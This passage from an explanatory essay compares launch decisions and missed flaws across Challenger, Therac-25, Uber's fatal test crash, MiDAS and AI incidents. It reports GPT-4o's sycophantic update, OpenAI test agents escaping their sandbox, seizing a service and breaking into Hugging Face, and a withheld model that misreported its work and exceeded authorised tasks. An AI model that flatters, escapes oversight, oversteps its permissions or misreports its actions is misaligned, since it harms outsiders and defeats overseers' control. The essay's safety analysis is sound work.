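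Each observation also seems harmless on its own, and the launch is on Monday. If the tester asks for a delay, her manager will probably ask her to show that the tool is dangerous, which would take another week of tests. If the tool then runs for a month without an accident, staff will get used to the stale rankings and work around them. NASA and one of its contractors made all these mistakes before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

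### Challenger's seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets had several segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments against burning gas, with the second meant as a backup to the first. In December 1982, NASA classified the seal as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew.

Ships recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, so engineers could inspect them. Some rings came back eroded or with soot behind them, which showed that hot gas had got past them. The worst soot came from a cold launch in January 1985. Later that year, engineers found erosion on a second ring, and NASA imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights unless somebody formally waived it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it six times in a row. Two senior managers above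 him, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, did not know about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's last flight.

On 31 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, sent a memo to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. In the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he warned that management might not realise how serious the O-ring erosion was, and called the policy of flying without fear of failure a mistake. But the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found no mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of readiness paperwork for the flight.

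On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning. Thiokol's engineers raised their concerns with NASA in a teleconference at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, thought they were recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions, and decided not to inform Aldrich, the programme manager.

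In a second call that evening, Boisjoly explained that the first ring had to seal the joint within a fraction of a second of ignition. Cold would stiffen the rubber, and he compared the effect to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring sealed too late, the second might not seal at all. Thiokol recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

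NASA's managers objected. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy protested that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He may have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but he told the Commission that people had quoted this remark out of context.

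Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, a senior Thiokol executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

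Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he and his colleagues tried instead to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, noted that no such proof was possible. Five of the seals held the next morning, so an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers had good reason to doubt the seals, but their doubt wasn't enough to stop the launch.

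The disagreement was not reported any higher. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the seals, because he considered the matter settled at his own level. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after it took off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

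### What the earlier flights showed

The argument about temperature that night centred on two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, which made temperature seem unimportant. Including the flights without damage would have shown that damage was more common at lower temperatures. According to the Commission's figures, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), the rings showed heat damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every launch below that temperature.

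NASA had flown 24 times, so three launches were below 61°F and seven flights in all had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest flights would all be among those seven is

7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 ≈ 1.7%.

This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because investigators chose the 61°F dividing line after seeing the data. It also can't show what would happen at 36°F, the air temperature when Challenger took off. But an engineer could have done the calculation in a few minutes from existing records. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, cites the Commission's finding that nobody had carefully analysed the rings' flight history.

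The same essay quotes Feynman's objection that NASA took each successful flight with damaged rings as evidence of safety, when the damage was a warning. Even without the damage, 24 flights without a disaster would have been weak evidence, because by the rule of three they show with 95% confidence only that the disaster rate is below about 1 in 8. Managers believed the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

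### Did the managers knowingly take the risk?

The Presidential Commission says that NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Some critics go further and say the managers understood the danger and risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

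In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded instead that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time engineers and managers saw new signs of damage, they studied them, recorded a reason to consider the damage tolerable and approved the next flight. They then compared new damage with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed for none. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Nobody has to decide to take a large risk, because each step looks small and comes with an analysis.

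If a few managers gambled, NASA could fix the problem by replacing them, but if Vaughan is right, their replacements would probably have gradually come to accept the same risks, so NASA needed to change how it made decisions.

The waivers are evidence that managers knew there was a problem. Somebody thought the damage serious enough to bar further flights, and Mulloy waived that restriction six times. Managers also played down the problem in their briefings. But they had technical reasons for confidence, including tests in which rings still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of them. Even Boisjoly, the launch's strongest opponent, testified that test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions. Since he had accepted some damage, it is hard to believe that everyone else was knowingly gambling.

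Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the accident better than the final evening, when the cold was new and the engineers said so. Still, Lund testified that he realised only days later that he and NASA had switched their usual roles, which sounds more like drift than a deliberate gamble.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI faced a much less dangerous launch decision in April 2025, with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing people. It flattered users and also encouraged their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

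OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the part of the training that had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. However, none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

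OpenAI therefore had to choose between trusting good numbers and acting on a vague feeling that something was wrong, and it decided to launch. It finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The trial with users was particularly misleading because sycophancy is a fault that people may enjoy. A larger trial measuring the same thing would probably have made the wrong conclusion look even more certain. The testers' unease was useful because it didn't depend on whether people liked the model. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers felt uneasy or how strongly they objected, so it is hard to judge how obvious the warning was.

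If OpenAI had delayed the launch by a few days, testers could have turned the unease into a test. For example, they could have written 50 conversations in which the user proposes something foolish, such as giving up a prescribed medicine after reading a blog post, and compared how often the old and new models agreed. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions.

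### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed weeks of warnings. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including an experimental one it never intended to release. The test environment was meant to isolate the models from the internet, but they got out of it. The table lists the main events from the OpenAI technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

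| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw AI agents communicating in an unexpected way and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
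| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity | OpenAI connected it to the attack and told Hugging Face |
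| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly | |

No single warning described the whole problem. The team that saw the behaviour in May was not leading the response in July. Responders treated the incident mainly as a compromised service, so they repaired the service. That was sensible given the damage they saw, but it did not address the models' repeated attempts to get out.

OpenAI had also seen earlier escapes that ended without serious harm. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that "models have broken out of sandboxes [isolated test environments] before" and that the company always tried to patch the weaknesses. People who deal with many small escapes this way may come to see them as routine maintenance, as NASA did with its damaged seals.

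Nobody has published the reasoning behind the decision of 27 June. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the test was supposed to make models hack, so an alert about hacking looked like a sign that the test was working. The staff may also have been overloaded. The Decoder cites four people who told Reuters that OpenAI often ran many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

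OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At Thiokol, by contrast, uncertainty about the seals counted in favour of launching. The new rule will sometimes interrupt an expensive training run unnecessarily, so its value depends on whether managers still support it after repeated false alarms.

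These decisions were about whether to continue a test, not whether to launch a product. But Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* argues that a model can harm outsiders long before a company releases it. A review that begins only when a release date approaches may therefore come too late. A company could treat its first internal use of a powerful model as a launch, with separate criteria and someone who can refuse permission.

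### Schedule pressure and dissent at OpenAI

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the incident. In emails seen by the newspaper, they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

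OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The article, which DT Next reprinted, relies partly on anonymous employees, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the emails' writers didn't yet know what would happen, so the emails are stronger evidence of schedule pressure than memories collected afterwards.

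OpenAI has also delayed or cancelled releases, in one case because it was unsure about a model's abilities. In August, it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after strengthening its safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

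On Monday, 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference.

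Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. But Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed might not remove the underlying problem. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but, as Barez noted, had not publicly defined its terms for the problems. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the next model meets the same standard or an easier one.

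Outside evaluators can help with that judgement, but only if employees are willing to talk to them. An employee who isn't sure which conversations the company allows may say nothing. A company can reduce that risk by writing down in advance what staff may tell evaluators, and by naming someone staff can ask when they aren't sure whether they may share a document.

### Warnings that came to nothing

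All these warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. When William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, was asked whether he would have acted differently had he known more, he said he certainly would have if he had already heard that week's testimony.

The records also overrepresent warnings that were right. Investigators search old emails after an accident and find the person who gave the correct warning, but nobody opens an inquiry when a wrong warning is ignored.

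| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| People ignored the warning | An inquiry finds it and asks why nobody listened | Everyone forgets it |
| People delayed the launch | They may find and fix the flaw, with little publicity | The delay looks like a waste of money |

The Challenger and Hugging Face warnings both belong in the top left cell. An organisation also needs to count the cases in the other three cells to learn how reliable such warnings are. If OpenAI's staff had received 300 similar alerts that year and correctly dismissed 299, the decision of 27 June would look more reasonable than if they had received only three. OpenAI has not published the number of alerts its staff received.

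But a warning can deserve a delay even if it will probably turn out to be wrong. Suppose a week's delay to the emergency-call tool costs $50,000, and the service values preventing a death at $10 million. If the delay would reliably reveal the flaw, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the flaw would kill someone is greater than

$50,000 / $10,000,000 = 0.5%.

If warnings of a certain kind are right 2% of the time, delaying for 100 of them costs $5 million and prevents two deaths, which the service values at $20 million. Delaying is therefore a good policy, although 98 of the delays will look pointless afterwards. Managers judged only by results would probably abandon the policy long before the second correct warning.

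An inquiry should therefore ask what people knew at the time and how much would have been lost by delaying. By that standard, the decision to launch Challenger still looks poor. The engineers had identified a specific way the seals could fail, the forecast temperature was far lower than at any earlier launch, and January afternoons in Florida are usually warmer than 53°F. The 27 June decision is harder to judge because nobody has published what the responders believed or what would have been lost by stopping the test.

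### A launch procedure

It is easier to resist pressure if people have already agreed what would stop a launch. Mulloy could complain that Thiokol was inventing a rule the night before because nobody had written a temperature limit for the joints. Had the same limit existed since 1985, he would have had to ask for an exception to it. Teams should therefore write their launch criteria before testing begins, when nobody knows which ones will be inconvenient. For the emergency-call tool, they might include these:

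| What the team measures | Who measures it | What blocks the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous rankings in 3,000 realistic calls | Doctors who did not help build the tool | Any dangerous ranking |
| Whether a second call about a patient updates the ranking | A tester with the real telephone software | Any missed update |
| How often dispatchers catch wrong rankings on a busy night | An outside tester | They catch fewer than 90% |
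| Concerns that no test covers | Every reviewer, in writing | Two reviewers independently report the same concern, until somebody has investigated it |

A missing result should also block the launch. Otherwise, the easiest way to meet a criterion is to skip the test. GPT-4o's uneasy testers could have used the last row to delay the update without first proving that something was wrong.

Each criterion has to measure a condition that affects safety. On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, argued that the booster was not qualified to fly below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reading absurd, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool even after several hours of extreme cold. The small rubber rings would cool much faster.

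One named person should have the authority to stop the launch, and their bonus and promotion should not depend on the launch date. This person needs to see every unresolved finding and every waiver, including those that more junior staff consider settled. Each waiver should state its reason and expire after one launch. A second request to waive the same criterion should go to someone more senior, so that six routine waivers can't accumulate without senior staff noticing.

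Disagreement is easier to record before a meeting than during one. The person in charge can ask each reviewer to answer privately in writing whether they would launch, what worries them most and what evidence would change their mind. The answers should go into the launch record with the decision-maker's replies. At NASA, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, but only after Thiokol's managers had announced their decision and the engineers had lost the argument earlier that night. Written answers would also bring together the observations of the tester, the telephone engineer and the dispatcher, if someone reads all three.

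A nervous reviewer with a veto could delay a useful system indefinitely, and patients may suffer if a better ambulance service arrives a year late. A concern should therefore trigger an investigation with a deadline rather than a permanent ban. At the deadline, the named person decides and signs a statement of the reasons. Teams should also be able to change a bad criterion, as long as they record the old version, the new one and who approved the change. These suggestions come mainly from studying failures, so there is little direct evidence of how many accidents they would prevent.

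*Reflections on safety* reports that the US Navy has lost no submarine certified under SUBSAFE, a programme it created in 1963 to ensure that submarine hulls were sound. The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified, partly because of schedule pressure. Certified submarines may have differed from uncertified ones in other ways too, but their record shows that a navy can insist on strict certification and still send its ships to sea.

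Testing time also needs protection, because testing comes near the end of a project and earlier delays cut into it. If the plan gives the emergency-call team 15 working days, those days should begin when developers hand over the final version. If the developers are four days late, the launch should move back four days. A manager who can't accept that could remove an unfinished feature, as long as the testers still get 15 days with the version that results.

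## How missed flaws cause disasters in high-risk systems

A system can go into use with a serious flaw and work well for years. The emergency-call tool might run all spring before a patient already in the queue collapses and his daughter rings from her own phone. Even then, a dispatcher who recognises the address could save him. A missed flaw kills someone only if something triggers it and every barrier between the flaw and the person is missing or fails. The number of people harmed then depends on how quickly somebody recognises the cause and how many copies of the system are in use.

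The flaws that spread most widely aren't always the ones that take longest to recognize. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers within hours, but everyone could see them crash. Only 11 units of one radiotherapy machine were in use, yet the model injured people for almost a year before anyone identified a software fault.

### Barriers that fail together

A dispatch system might have three checks to keep a bad ranking from causing a patient's death. A dispatcher can overrule the tool, a supervisor reviews long waits, and a nurse calls back patients in the queue. If each check fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail for only one in 1,000 bad rankings.

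But a busy night makes all three people more likely to slip. Say one night in ten is so busy that each check fails 64% of the time, while on other nights each fails only 4% of the time. Each check still fails 10% of the time overall. If bad rankings are equally common every night, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.64³ + 0.9 × 0.04³ ≈ 0.026,

or 26 in 1,000. A manager who had measured each check separately and multiplied the results would have underestimated the danger by a factor of 26.

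The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how barriers fail. In *Human Error* (1990), he separated the mistakes of people at the controls, which have an immediate effect, from weaknesses that designers and managers leave in a system long beforehand. He later called these latent conditions. They include latent software flaws, a thin night shift, or an alarm that staff have learned to ignore. Reason pictured the barriers as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move about. An accident happens when the holes line up. If managers only discipline the dispatcher, the other holes remain. The picture doesn't explain why the holes line up, and the busy night shows that the cause need not be bad luck.

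The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because they introduce new interactions. Perrow concluded that society should abandon a few technologies, including nuclear power, rather than try to perfect them.

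Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control disagreed with Perrow. They found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents, because staff trained constantly and were free to report mistakes. Perrow's supporters can answer that the accident hasn't happened yet, which makes his claim hard to refute. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some dangerous interactions will get past any review, so designers should leave people time to notice them and stop the system.

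Leveson, whose STPA method appeared earlier, objects to describing an accident as a chain of events in which each causes the next. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she points out that investigators choose where the chain starts. An account of the patient's death could start with the dispatcher who ignored the second call, or a year earlier with the manager who cut the night shift. Investigators often trace the chain back to an operator's mistake and stop there. Chains also leave out pressures that affect every link at once, such as a tight budget. Leveson prefers to ask why the system's safety controls didn't prevent the accident.

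Investigators still need the exact sequence of events, because nobody can repair the fault without it. But a repair that prevents one sequence may leave others that can still cause accidents, as hospitals learned with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Eleven Therac-25 radiotherapy machines, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), went into use, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machines gave patients massive overdoses. Three patients died from the overdoses, including one who already had terminal cancer. A fourth died of her cancer, but if she had lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation. The other two survived with lasting injuries.

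The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Producing X-rays took about 100 times as much beam current, and a metal filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the X-ray current came on while the turntable was in the electron position, nothing would weaken the beam before it reached the patient.

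An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software instead, some of it reused from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It still put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

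On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and checked for corrections only at the start of that time, so it kept the X-ray settings for the beam. Another part of the program did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.

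The screen showed the treatment she wanted. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual didn't explain. It also showed an underdose, because the overdose had overwhelmed the detectors. Operators saw harmless error messages all the time, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later.

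The same programming mistake existed in the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 used for teaching blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students arrived. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the flaw was only a nuisance. Years of safe treatment with the Therac-20 therefore showed that its hardware worked, but were poor evidence that its software was safe.

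AECL was slow to believe that its machine could be at fault.

| Accident | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he asked about was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Blamed a switch that it could not get to fail, then claimed that its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar ones |
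| Tyler, March 1986 | Could not reproduce the fault, and suggested that the hospital had an electrical problem |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Reproduced the overdose after the hospital's physicist explained how fast to type |
| Yakima, January 1987 | Found a second, unrelated software flaw |

These answers weakened another safeguard by making hospital staff less suspicious. Yakima's physicist later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned, because the claimed improvement in safety was so large. Each hospital saw one strange injury and heard that no other hospital had seen any. Tyler put its machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and four days later the machine overdosed a second patient there. This time, the physicist Fritz Hager and the operator repeated the keystrokes she had used until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will.

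The flaw behind the 1987 accident was even harder to trigger in a test. While the machine was being set up, the program added one to a counter on every pass through a checking routine, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. The overdose happened because the operator gave the "set" command at that moment. If such commands arrive at random, a tester who tried 50 of them would have about an 82% chance of never triggering the flaw, since (255/256)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.82.

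AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, missed several chances to catch its flaws. The safety analysis excluded software errors, and the tests evidently didn't include fast corrections by the operator. After the machine began injuring patients, AECL received warnings but didn't act on them properly. Its repair after the Hamilton accident probably addressed the wrong cause. The final repairs included hardware that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) admitted that nobody could be certain they had found every software error, but was confident that the new protections would prevent another catastrophe.

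Nobody has established which software errors, if any, caused the first three accidents. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so only partial information exists about how AECL wrote and checked the program. One person wrote it over several years, and Leveson and Turner could learn nothing about that person's training.

The case is also unusual because it involved coding errors. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come instead from mistakes about what the software should do, such as failing to provide for a situation. The Uber crash is a more typical example.

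### Uber's test car, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo converted by Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing, when the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table uses the car's own data, from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

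| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between standing still and moving along the next lane |
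| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around, so a one-second delay on braking began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turned the wheel |

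The sensors had detected her in good time. But whenever her label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it wasn't designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a marked crossing, although it could sometimes predict such a path for somebody it had tracked consistently.

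Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, not just to make the impact less severe.

That last rule may have mattered a great deal. When the emergency began, the car was doing about 19.3 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that this car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. Its stopping distance at full braking was therefore

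19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres.

Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Uber's software could not have braked that hard, because it limited braking to about three-quarters of full force and limited how quickly the force could build up.

Two barriers might have made up for these weaknesses. Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

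The other barrier was the operator. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with about one second left. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent about a third of the driving time looking towards where she had put it. If she had been watching the road, she would have had an estimated two to four seconds to begin reacting. Uber had switched from two people in each car to one in autumn 2017. Its cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

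The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Leveson's objection applies here, because a chain of events that ends with the operator looking at her phone leaves out Uber's choice to depend on her. The NTSB's report did discuss that choice.

Uber only partly missed the pedestrian flaw. It trained its operators with dummies that moved into the road, and operators said they often met people crossing away from crossings. The company knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to handle it, so the failure came at the fourth escape point, acting on what people have noticed. It is less clear whether any engineer knew beforehand that a changing label could erase a person's path. Uber's cars had driven the 11-mile route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles, but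 showing that a car is as safe as a human driver would take hundreds of times as many miles.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

A single accident shows how a missed flaw can cause harm, but not how often this happens. Medical devices provide a little more evidence of frequency, because the FDA lists both the devices it has cleared and those that manufacturers have recalled. It clears nearly all AI devices through a route called 510(k), which doesn't require a new test on patients.

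Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the two lists for 950 AI devices. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, which covered about 935,000 units.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The 43.4% is a share of recall events, and one device could have many. The researchers estimate that about 97% of the AI devices had no recalls in their first year. An early recall suggests that the flaw was present at launch and that ordinary use soon exposed it, although some recalls concern later changes to a device.

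Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for type of company, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Because recalls are rare, this odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities, unlike those in the code-review experiments. Public companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. This might reflect pressure from investors to launch early, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or wider use and closer scrutiny of the companies' devices.

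Devices without clinical tests plausibly had flaws that only real patients would trigger, which is the second escape point, but the records aren't enough to confirm this. Companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways, and some may have validated their devices without saying so publicly. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a careful company may recall a device before it hurts anyone, while others fix flaws through software updates that never count as recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the study's numbers.

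### Michigan's false fraud findings

Missed flaws can also take away people's income. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. MiDAS mainly used fixed rules rather than a trained model, but AI systems that make the same kinds of decisions now count as high-risk in the EU.

One of MiDAS's methods was to spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, this method put her pay at $500 a week for the whole quarter, so she seemed to have been working while she claimed. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case.

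People could have to repay the benefits in question and pay a penalty of four times that amount, so somebody who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some of them went bankrupt.

In 2017, the agency reported on its review of almost 63,000 fraud findings from the program's first two years. About 40,000 had involved no human judgement, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had taken some part in roughly 22,600, and 44% of those were wrong. This made about 44,000 wrong findings in total. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by some of the people affected.

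The error rate was 44% in cases with human involvement and 85% in cases without it, but human involvement was still a weak safeguard. Staff may have trusted the program's flags or had too little time to check them. The cases they handled may also have been different from the start, so the difference in error rates can't show how many errors they prevented.

It is unclear how the agency tested the fraud rules before launch, or whether anyone tried them on old claims with known outcomes. The flaws may have escaped because no test triggered them, but somebody chose the rule that treated people who did not respond as guilty. After launch, people complained and appealed, but the agency kept issuing automatic findings until 2015. The problem took longer to recognize partly because each person received a separate letter and could not see the other 44,000 mistakes.

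### The strike on a school in Minab

It is still uncertain whether a software flaw contributed to the most recent disaster discussed here. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles struck a school in Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

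The article relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who blame outdated intelligence, haste, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

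That listing went into Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. With Maven, work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The officials said some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

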